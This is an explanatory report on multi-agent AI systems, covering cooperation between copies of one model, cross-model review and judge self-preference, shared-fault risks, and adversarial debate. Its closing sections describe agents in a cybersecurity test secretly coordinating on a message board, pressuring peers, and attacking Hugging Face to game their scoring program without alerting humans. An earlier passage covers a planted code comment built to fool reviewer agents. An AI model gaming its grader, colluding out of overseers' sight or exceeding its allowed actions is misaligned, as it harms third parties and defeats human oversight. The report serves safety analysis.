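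Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 teams reached a truce in 98% of the runs, sometimes after one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The copies shared weights, but their instructions gave them different goals. Using one model therefore can't prevent a conflict that the designer has written into the prompts. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly than in these tests, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

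### Comparing copies with mixed teams

Testing whether a shared model makes cooperation easier requires giving the same joint task to copies of one model and to mixed teams, which few researchers have done.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), different models played each other in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, larger models always cooperated with their own copies, and they also cooperated with each other. But whenever one of them was paired with a model of 8 billion parameters, the small model defected and the larger one defected in response. Cooperation didn't require identical weights, only that both models tended to cooperate. In another game, where the players want to match but prefer different options, the outcome depended on a model's seat, or perhaps on which option was listed first, rather than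 on which model it was. This fits the earlier point about labels.

Making a plan and dividing up the work is harder than choosing an action in a game. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first compared single agents with teams of copies on an equal budget. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different topics at the same time, an orchestrated team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, the four team designs scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent.

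One of the Minecraft tasks was to craft a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting. Across all the tasks, an orchestrated team took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Coordination therefore takes extra turns for copies too, even if they understand each other perfectly.

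The researchers then tried 13 mixed teams on 100 web research tasks. In seven of the teams, an orchestrator on one model directed subagents on another. The last column gives the score of an orchestrated team made entirely of copies of the stronger model.

| Orchestrator | Subagents | Mixed team | Copies of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 19% | 34% |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | 21% | 34% |
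| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | 17% | 37% |

The mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average. Six of them paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company, so the weak model's mistakes could explain the loss. All three of these model pairs did better with the stronger model as the subagents, which did most of the searching.

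The last row is more revealing because it combines two strong models from different companies. This team scored 17%, compared with 34% for GPT-5 copies and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro copies. It also did worse than the teams that included a much weaker model. This is the study's best evidence that different models have trouble working together, but it comes from one team and 100 tasks. The researchers also gave every model the same prompts, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

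The baselines are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim, Gu and colleagues give 32% instead of 43% for what appears to be the same team of Sonnet 4.5 copies. Measured against 32%, the team with a Sonnet 3.7 orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 subagents did ten points better than the copies instead of one point worse.

The other six mixed teams debated as equals, and their scores ranged from 6 points below to 6 points above those of teams made of copies of the stronger model. The average gain was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 100 tasks. Debating teams may have lost less because each agent works on the whole task, so misunderstanding another agent's message does less harm than misunderstanding an orchestrator's instructions.

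*Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* mainly studied instructions. One agent, the guide, helped by outlining a solution, for example, and another, the solver, worked out the answer. The strong models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the weak ones were Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows how each weak solver did when guided by a copy of itself and by a stronger model.

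| Solver | Guide | School mathematics | Programming | Delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 58% | 26% | 69.5% |
| Qwen | GPT-4o | 46% | 20% | 66.8% |
| Qwen | Claude | 48% | 22% | 64.8% |
| Llama | Llama | 46% | 54% | 69.2% |
| Llama | GPT-4o | 48% | 50% | 62.8% |
| Llama | Claude | 38% | 54% | 65.5% |

In ten of the 12 comparisons, the weak solver did worse with a strong guide than with a copy of itself. The researchers suggest that the weak models couldn't follow the complex reasoning in the strong models' guidance and ignored or misread parts of it. If so, a copy has an advantage as a guide because it explains things at a level the solver can follow.

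The mathematics and programming tests had only 50 problems each and the routing test had 20, so a four-point gap in programming is a difference of two problems. The paper also reports the same scores for a baseline that it describes as weak agents working alone, so it is unclear whether the strong models gave any guidance in those runs. The weak models are so small that the test provides little evidence about a team of, for instance, Claude and GPT models of similar strength.

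The researchers improved their pairs' results by having the strong model adjust its help to signs of confusion in the solver's answer. The help ranged from a simple check to a full breakdown of the problem. The average mathematics score rose from 45% to 64%, and to 69% when the solver could also consult examples of past successes. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 51%. On programming, the adjusted guidance did no better than step-by-step prompting until the researchers added the examples. Poorly adapted messages may therefore cause at least part of the performance loss from pairing unlike models, and a designer can change the messages without changing the models.

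A shared workspace is another way to reduce dependence on messages. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one agent worked on long research tasks and shared partial results through a common hub. Each agent's accuracy improved until the team had about five members, then levelled off. Each agent also made fewer searches and page visits as the team grew, because it could reuse what others had found. *AgentFugue* also tested mixed teams, adding models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers to a Qwen agent one at a time. Its chart of these teams compares each model with the same model working alone, which can show whether a model benefits from joining a team, but not whether it would have done better in a team of its own copies.

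None of these experiments compares mixed teams with copies on a large shared project, such as building software over several hours, where agents have to match on some choices and differ on others. A fair test would take two models of similar ability and compare a team of copies of each with a mixed team, giving all three teams the same budget and adapting the instructions to each model. Anthropic's game-building test could be a starting point, since it already measures completed changes and shared code. For now, the evidence that copies cooperate better on such projects is mainly one poor result for Gemini directing GPT-5 and the general finding that similar models make similar choices.

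## Can a copy check another copy's work?

In many systems, one agent writes something and another reviews it. For example, a second agent might read a change to the login code before it goes live. Reviewing requires little of the coordination that joint projects do, but the reviewer must notice the author's mistakes. If both agents run on the same model, a mistake that looked right to the author may also look right to the reviewer.

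A copy still catches some mistakes. The model in the earlier example is right 95% of the time on easy yes-or-no questions and 32.5% of the time on hard ones. Suppose a second copy answers each question from scratch and objects when its answer differs from the first copy's. In 100 questions, the first copy makes about 30 mistakes and the second catches 11.6, or 39%. A different model with the same average accuracy and unrelated weak points would catch 21, or 70%.

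The different model would also object to more right answers. When two agents are equally accurate, the number of questions that only the author gets right must equal the number that only the reviewer gets right. The copy therefore raises 11.6 false alarms and the other model 21, and half of each one's objections are wrong. A reviewer that only repeats the task is not much use, whichever model it runs on. Review is useful only if checking an answer is easier than producing it, or if the reviewer has evidence that the author lacked.

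### The same weights in a new session

A model can review its work in the same conversation, or a copy can review it in a new session. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected an error in their own output 64.5% less often, on average, than the same error when it came from outside, a gap it calls a "blind spot". Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake made the models more likely to correct it, so they often had the knowledge they needed. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the average covers 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, so it may not apply to current flagships.

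This part of the problem comes from the conversation, not the weights, so a copy in a new session should avoid it. *Cross-Context Review* reported that new sessions did better, but its author later found that one run had records of doubtful origin. With that run excluded, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports F1 scores of 28.6% for new sessions and 27.1% for same-conversation reviews, a difference that could be chance. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct.

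### Measuring how alike two models are

A new session doesn't help with mistakes that come from the weights. For those, the value of a second model depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the author's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measure the overlap with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which Zinner later applied to a larger set of models. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

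CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For one multiple-choice question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. If they give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), this is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all the options, which the researchers then average over all the questions. For questions with k options,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

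where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, which are close to their accuracies if the models are well calibrated. The second term assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their choice. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, with the same wrong answer on 8 of those 12. They therefore agree on 80 questions, an observed agreement of 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347 = 0.42, out of a maximum of 1. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement and gives 0.50 here. CAPA is more useful for choosing a reviewer, because a reviewer that reaches a different wrong answer still has a reason to object.

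### Judges and the models they resemble

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a judge model favours models like itself. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine open models then acted as judges, marking the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

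All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B did worse on the multiple-choice version, scoring 41% to Llama's 51%.

Some of this correlation arises because better models share more right answers with a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained significant for each. The most likely reason is that a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, which also explains the inflated grades in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Excluding the judge's own model from a comparison therefore removes only part of the bias.

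The same paper tested models as teachers. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. Goel and colleagues paired four small models with three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, 4.1 points below their small teachers. After training on the teachers' labels, which contained mistakes, the larger models gained 7.4 points and overtook their teachers.

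The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). To see why, the researchers trained each larger model on the true answers. On questions that this version got wrong but the teacher got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned something from the teacher that training on the true answers hadn't brought out. Combining everything that could be learned from either source would have added 14.1 points. A copy has little of this complementary knowledge to offer as a teacher or reviewer.

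Different models may also be getting less useful as checks on each other, because more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested for this trend by sorting 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025. They don't show that making a reviewer less similar would improve it, because nobody knows how to change a model's similarity without also changing its ability.

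### Models that prefer their own answers

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tells these apart by comparing a judge's scores with trusted reference judgments. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead compare each judge's rankings with those of other judges. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. The paper measures a judge's bias as the average rank the other seven judges gave its answer minus the rank it gave that answer itself.

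All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its work highly. Showing the judges who wrote each answer lowered the average bias by 0.09 places. The models therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or choice of evidence, and hiding the names doesn't prevent that.

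Doctors have not finished checking the rankings, so some judges may have been right to rate their own answers higher than other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, includes human ratings. For most pairs of a judge and a related model, the judge favored that model's responses more than people did, even after subtracting the excess preference that six unrelated judges showed for the same responses.

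In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal, and found that more capable models often showed more self-preference. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time cut the bias by an average of 31.5%. Ansari and colleagues got no such benefit from giving judges a list of five criteria (the bias was 1.22 places with the list and 1.26 without), but their judges still gave an overall ranking that didn't have to follow the criteria.

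Self-preference matters most when a judge chooses between candidates. In a mixed team, a judge that runs on one member's model will tend to pick that member's work. The effect of self-preference on a pass-or-fail review is less clear. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower out of 5, so a copy can prefer its own model's work to any rival's and still grade it strictly.

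### Who should review the code?

In March 2026, *The Specification as Quality Gate* found no study that directly measured the failures shared by an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it with no other information. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring this in July. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (in OpenAI's Codex) each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts by reading the problem and the program, without running anything, and submitted a final version of each. A program counted as working if it passed hidden tests.

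| Author | Reviewer | Working before review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Working after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
| GPT | GPT | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT | Claude | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |

A GPT copy fixed almost two thirds of the failing GPT programs, so review helped even when the writer and reviewer were the same model. Claude fixed five more, but no reviewed version of the GPT programs did better than Claude's own unreviewed drafts, so the developer could have asked Claude to write the code instead. When Claude wrote the drafts, GPT fixed no more failures than a Claude copy did and broke four times as many working programs. The reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer,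 which agrees with most of the evidence on mixed teams.

Some of the GPT failures were superficial. Claude fixed one program just by removing formatting marks that had stopped it from running. Every reviewer also had to submit a complete program, which may have encouraged rewriting. In one case, GPT replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. A reviewer that could only comment would have done less damage.

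Song's experiment used 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by a new Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. As with the mixtures of drafts, combining different models helps less when compared with using copies of the stronger model.

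The reviews did differ by model. On average, two Claude reviews of the same work shared 52% of the errors that either found, while a Claude review and a GPT review shared 46%. With the same prompt, Claude scored higher on code (40.7% against 29.8%) and GPT higher on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%). The different models also raised a particular kind of false alarm, objecting that features or tools the author had used did not exist. Song suggests this may reflect differences in training data.

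One researcher produced these figures with an automatic matching program, and nobody checked its results by hand. Most of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, but the program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of their findings. The errors were also planted, so they are a poor test of the mistakes Claude makes without noticing.

### Checks that don't rely on rereading

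All these reviewers judged the work by reading it, which can be unreliable. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, the models rejected between 25% and 75% of correct programs, depending on the model and the problem set. On one problem set, when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 87.9% of correct ones, up from 35.9%. Almost half of the explanations for wrong rejections claimed an error in the program's logic, often without a testable example.

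Running the program gives a reviewer evidence from outside its weights, as the documents and tools discussed earlier do. This fits a survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), which found that self-correction works on tasks where reliable external feedback is available.

A test compares the code's result for a given input with an expected result. A copy that chooses the expected result can repeat the author's mistake. Suppose the specification limits login sessions to one hour, but the author's code allows 24. A copy that reads the code may write a test that expects 24 hours, and the code will pass. A copy that reads only the specification is more likely to expect one hour and expose the error.

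Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models. They collected faulty programs that the models had written, excluding those whose faults were easy to find, and asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from only the task description detected 25%. Adding the code to the description in a new conversation lowered detection by 9 to 18 points. The number of tests and the share of the code they ran did not explain the gap, so the researchers suspect that the tests' expected results were wrong.

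Both conditions used the same model, so the difference came from what the tester read. A designer can get this improvement simply by having a copy write the tests before it sees any code. Even then, the tests missed three quarters of these faults, and *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still need to check the expected results. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) finds that tests written by models are much better at catching the kinds of errors models make than the kinds people make.

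A copy can check facts in the same way. If a report cites a regulation, a copy that opens the regulation can compare the two texts instead of relying on the model's memory to judge whether the claim sounds right. It might still misread the regulation. But tests and sources cover only part of the work. No test will reveal that a security requirement is missing from the specification, and the reviewing copies in Ganesh and colleagues' code experiment passed programs with recurring security flaws.

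### The price of a false alarm

When no test or source can settle whether work is correct, the designer has to choose a reviewer by weighing missed errors against false alarms. Suppose an author agent makes an error in 10% of items. A reviewer on the same model catches 40% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items. A weaker model from another company catches 55%, because it has different blind spots, but wrongly flags 15%.

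| Per 100 items | No reviewer | Same model | Different, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Errors that escape | 10 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | – | 47% | 29% |

For every 100 items, switching to the different model prevents 1.5 more errors and causes nine more false alarms. If the two reviewers cost the same to run, the switch is worthwhile only if the average escaped error does more harm than six false alarms. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each false alarm, that means more harm than the loss of an hour's work. A flaw in the login code probably does that much harm, unlike a clumsy sentence in an internal memo.

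The break-even point depends on how often the author errs. If e is the author's error rate, Δc the rise in the share of errors caught and Δf the rise in the share of sound work flagged, an escaped error must cost more than

Δf(1 − e) / (Δc × e)

false alarms. With the same two reviewers, this is about 1.6 if the author errs on 30% of items and about 33 if it errs on 2%. As authors improve, there is more sound work to flag by mistake and less to catch, so a reviewer's false alarms matter more.

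The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens after the reviewer flags an error. If the reviewer can rewrite the work without further checks, a false alarm may break something that was correct, as GPT's reviews of Claude's programs did. If the reviewer must instead supply an input on which the program fails, a computer can reject many false alarms with very little computation. The reviewer that catches more errors may then be the better choice even when each error does little harm.

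## What happens when one fault reaches every copy?

When all the agents in a system run on one model, a single event can change how every agent behaves at once. A misleading document, a model update, or an outage at the company that hosts the model can reach every copy, even if the copies never communicate. One persuasive agent can also mislead the others, but only if they can read its messages. A reviewer that runs on the author's model may miss what the author missed, but that affects one piece of work at a time.

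### A misleading input, an update and an outage

Farmers who plant a single crop risk losing everything to one disease. *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on the risks of multi-agent systems, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for a similar risk among AI agents built on one model. An attacker's prompt, an unusual case or a situation unlike the training data can make every agent fail in the same way at the same moment. The operator sees that several agents checked the work and agreed, so the shared error looks like a correct result.

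Suppose a comment in the login code falsely claims that another service already rejects expired passwords, and the comment fools one model 80% of the time. It would then fool a majority of five reviewers running on that model 94% of the time. If four of the five ran on other models that it fooled only 10% of the time, it would fool a majority about 4% of the time. An attacker who knows which model the reviewers use can also test versions of the comment on a copy of that model until one works.

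The benefit of mixing models depends on whether the others lack the weakness. The Gradient Institute warns that models from different companies can still form a monoculture if they learned from similar data, citing Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong answer. It also advises operators to treat unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign. This advice makes sense only for such questions, because copies in the earlier voting example were right far more often when they were unanimous than when they split 3–2. Distrusting every unanimous vote would therefore mean discarding the better answers.

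A model update can also introduce a fault into every copy at once. Developers often refer to a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version that name stands for. Suppose a new version is better overall but misses a certain login flaw 60% of the time, up from 5%. The chance that a majority of five copies misses the flaw rises from 0.1% to 68%, and the copies still agree with each other. If one of the five moves to the new version first, the majority misses the flaw only 0.9% of the time, and the developer can see what has changed from the new copy's disagreements with the old ones.

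The effect of sharing a provider depends on how the system uses its agents. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, and their outages are independent.

| System | Time unable to work | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All agents on one provider | 0.5% | 44 hours |
| Agents on both providers, and the task needs all of them | 1.0% | 87 hours |
| Agents on both providers, and either group can do the task alone | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |

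A second provider makes a system less reliable if the agents depend on each other, and far more reliable if one group can replace the other. The second group can only replace the first if the developer has already tested the prompts on its model. Outages may also coincide if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company. Copies can make recovery harder by all retrying at the same moment, much like the copies that flooded a job queue in Anthropic's experiment.

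### When a better shared model makes everyone worse off

A shared model can do harm even when it works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this in a mathematical model of firms that compete to hire.

For example, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. One candidate is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and each firm hires its highest-ranked available candidate. A human recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An AI model does better, ranking that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Human recruiters at the two firms make independent mistakes, but the model gives both firms the same ranking.

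| Who ranks the candidates | Firm 1 hires the outstanding candidate | Firm 2 does | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter at each firm | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| The model at firm 1, a recruiter at firm 2 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| The model at both firms | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the model, whatever the other firm does. The model raises firm 1's chance from 44% to 50.5% if firm 2 uses a recruiter, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if firm 2 also uses the model. Both firms therefore adopt it, and both end up with a lower chance than if neither had. When the shared ranking puts the outstanding candidate last, both firms overlook that person, whereas a second recruiter often corrects the first one's mistake.

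Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose and that leaves them worse off on average. This holds under conditions that common mathematical models of imperfect ranking satisfy. Not every more accurate algorithm has this effect, though. In the example, two firms do better sharing a model than with two recruiters once the model ranks the outstanding candidate last less than 12% of the time. Accuracy also outweighed variety in one of Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations.

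The dilemma arises because each firm chooses for itself. A designer who controls all the agents can choose the combination with the best total, which in this example is one model and one recruiter. Separate companies can't easily do that. If they each buy the best available code reviewer and it is the same one, a flaw it overlooks can pass review at every company.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides how often every system fails the same person by how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. For the five copies in the earlier voting example, this ratio is about 23. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. Copies in a multi-agent system usually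 run on unchanged weights, so they have fewer ways to diverge than the adapted models in those tests.

### A hostile agent in a debate

Copies that debate can also pass a fault to each other. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested whether a different model reduces this risk or increases it. Three agents debated for five rounds. In some debates, a prompt told one agent to commit to a plausible wrong answer, argue for it briefly and express no doubt.

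In a control test, the hostile agent and both honest agents were copies of the same model. The researchers then replaced one of the honest copies with an honest agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the flip rate, which is the share of questions that every honest agent answered correctly at first but at least one of them had wrong by the end.

| Model and questions | Three honest copies | Two honest copies, one hostile copy | One honest copy, one honest gpt-oss, one hostile copy |
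|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, contest mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, contest mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

A hostile copy more than doubled the flip rate for Llama and raised it from almost nothing on the science problems. On contest mathematics with GPT-4.1, it made little difference overall. The honest copies gave 1,173 right answers both with and without it, though not on exactly the same questions. The hostile copy stopped some agents from correcting a mistake and others from abandoning a right answer.

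Replacing an honest Llama agent with an honest gpt-oss agent lowered the flip rate in all three settings. This comparison can overstate the swap's benefit because the honest agents counted in the last column include gpt-oss itself. If gpt-oss keeps its right answers more reliably than Llama, the rate falls even if the remaining Llama copy is no harder to mislead. On the science problems, the honest agents' accuracy after one round of revision was 70.2% with gpt-oss and 69.1% without it, so the swap protected right answers but made the group only slightly more accurate.

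Another experiment avoids this problem. It started with three honest copies and replaced one with a different model, which was either honest or hostile. The replacement was gpt-oss-120b for the two larger models and Gemma 2B for the small one. The agents counted in the accuracy figures began every debate with almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the figures for mixed panels cover only the two remaining copies.

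| Third agent | Llama-3.1-70B, contest mathematics | GPT-4.1, contest mathematics | Llama 1B, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest copy | 41.8% | 74.8% | 40.1% |
| Honest different model | 71.1% | 81.4% | 43.7% |
| Hostile different model | 21.8% | 74.5% | 33.2% |

An honest gpt-oss agent raised the final accuracy of the Llama copies by 29 points, and a hostile one lowered it by 20. If a trusted model turned hostile, their accuracy would therefore be 49 points lower. Nilayam and colleagues call this difference the replacement cost, but they calculate it from the share of changed answers that end up wrong, not from accuracy.

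That measure understates the danger. For the Llama copies, the share was 89.1% with a third copy and 90.0% with a hostile gpt-oss, so the paper puts the harm of the hostile agent at only 0.9 points. But the copies changed their answers 12.3% of the time in the first case and 44.2% in the second, so far more answers went wrong. The choice of measure also affects the paper's estimate of how likely the new model could be to turn hostile before adding it stopped paying off. Measured by final accuracy, this break-even probability is

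gain from an honest model / (gain from an honest model + loss from a hostile one)

| Model and questions | Break-even probability in the paper | Based on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, contest mathematics | 98.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, contest mathematics | 87.6% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 76.5% | 34% |

Few designers would add a model with a one-in-three chance of being hostile, so the experiment still favours adding a different, honest model in ordinary use. But it doesn't show that variety caused the gain. The Llama copies probably benefited because gpt-oss is a stronger model, and the experiment didn't include a panel made only of gpt-oss copies.

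The experiment also gave no sign that copies are easier to mislead when the hostile agent is a copy of the same model. After one round, the Llama copies were right 34.2% of the time with a hostile gpt-oss and 40.6% with a hostile copy. The two figures come from slightly different sets of answers, but gpt-oss did at least as much harm. This fits the hiring experiment described earlier, in which one evaluator's bias spread to others that ran on different models. The hostile agent's arguments may not have mattered much. In a small test with 100 questions per version, a wrong answer with no argument misled the GPT-4.1 copies about as often as one with a long false derivation.

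### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both describe what the agents did as a group. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the second report with a researcher from Redwood Research.

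About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents divided up work, reserved shared resources, vetoed each other's plans and, near the end, signed messages to prevent impersonation. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

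About 700 agents joined the attack. METR looked at the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% joined. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed a working method, and then it rose within hours. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another dropped its proposal to email a real person after a peer vetoed it. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

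Under pressure from the group, some agents also ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own attempts at the task. When one agent hesitated over such an experiment, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the information would save hundreds.

### Did the agents follow each other because they were copies?

Anderson (2026) of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the misbehaviour in these incidents was correlated across instances, so when one copy starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to do the same. Bad ideas can spread through messages, or many agents can meet the same trigger in a shared environment. Anderson recommends that the monitor watching a group of agents always run on a different model, ideally one from a different family. He calls some of his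 claims speculative, and he wrote without METR's findings, which came out the same day.

Some of the evidence fits an explanation based on shared weights. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent set up the main board without knowing that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes within hours of each other. New agents often understood very terse messages at once, which METR suggests may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

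But the 95% could reflect which model OpenAI ran most. Neither report gives the number of agents launched on each model, so readers can't calculate what share of each model's copies joined. The figure of more than 90% also describes a selected group because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Most agents in the test never took part, although they included copies of the same model.

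Which agents took part depended largely on their tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. Agents with impossible tasks wanted the same thing, a way to trick the program that scored them.

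That common goal shows up in the agents' reasoning. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or return a favour. The investigators didn't check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents had their own reason to join, though seeing others take part could still have removed their doubts. One agent that knew the attack was out of bounds justified it as "task impossible, peers doing it".

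Training is another possible cause. OpenAI trains its models to work with subagents through an official messaging tool, and it trained the research model specifically for persistence and collaboration. It believes the habit of working together carried over to situations without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents found notes that others had left in shared systems and began using those systems to communicate, which the training rewarded. The more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, became more common as training went on.

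Shared training and shared weights are hard to separate, because training gives the copies their common habits. If the cause lies in one set of weights, adding almost any other model would help, but if it lies in how companies train agents to collaborate, another company's model could behave the same way. Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, which makes a cause specific to one model less likely.

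The attack could not have reached this scale without the board, whatever habits the agents shared. Isolated copies might have had the same idea, but they couldn't have passed a working method to hundreds of others within hours. Cutting off the board would have prevented that spread whether the agents were copies of one model or different models.

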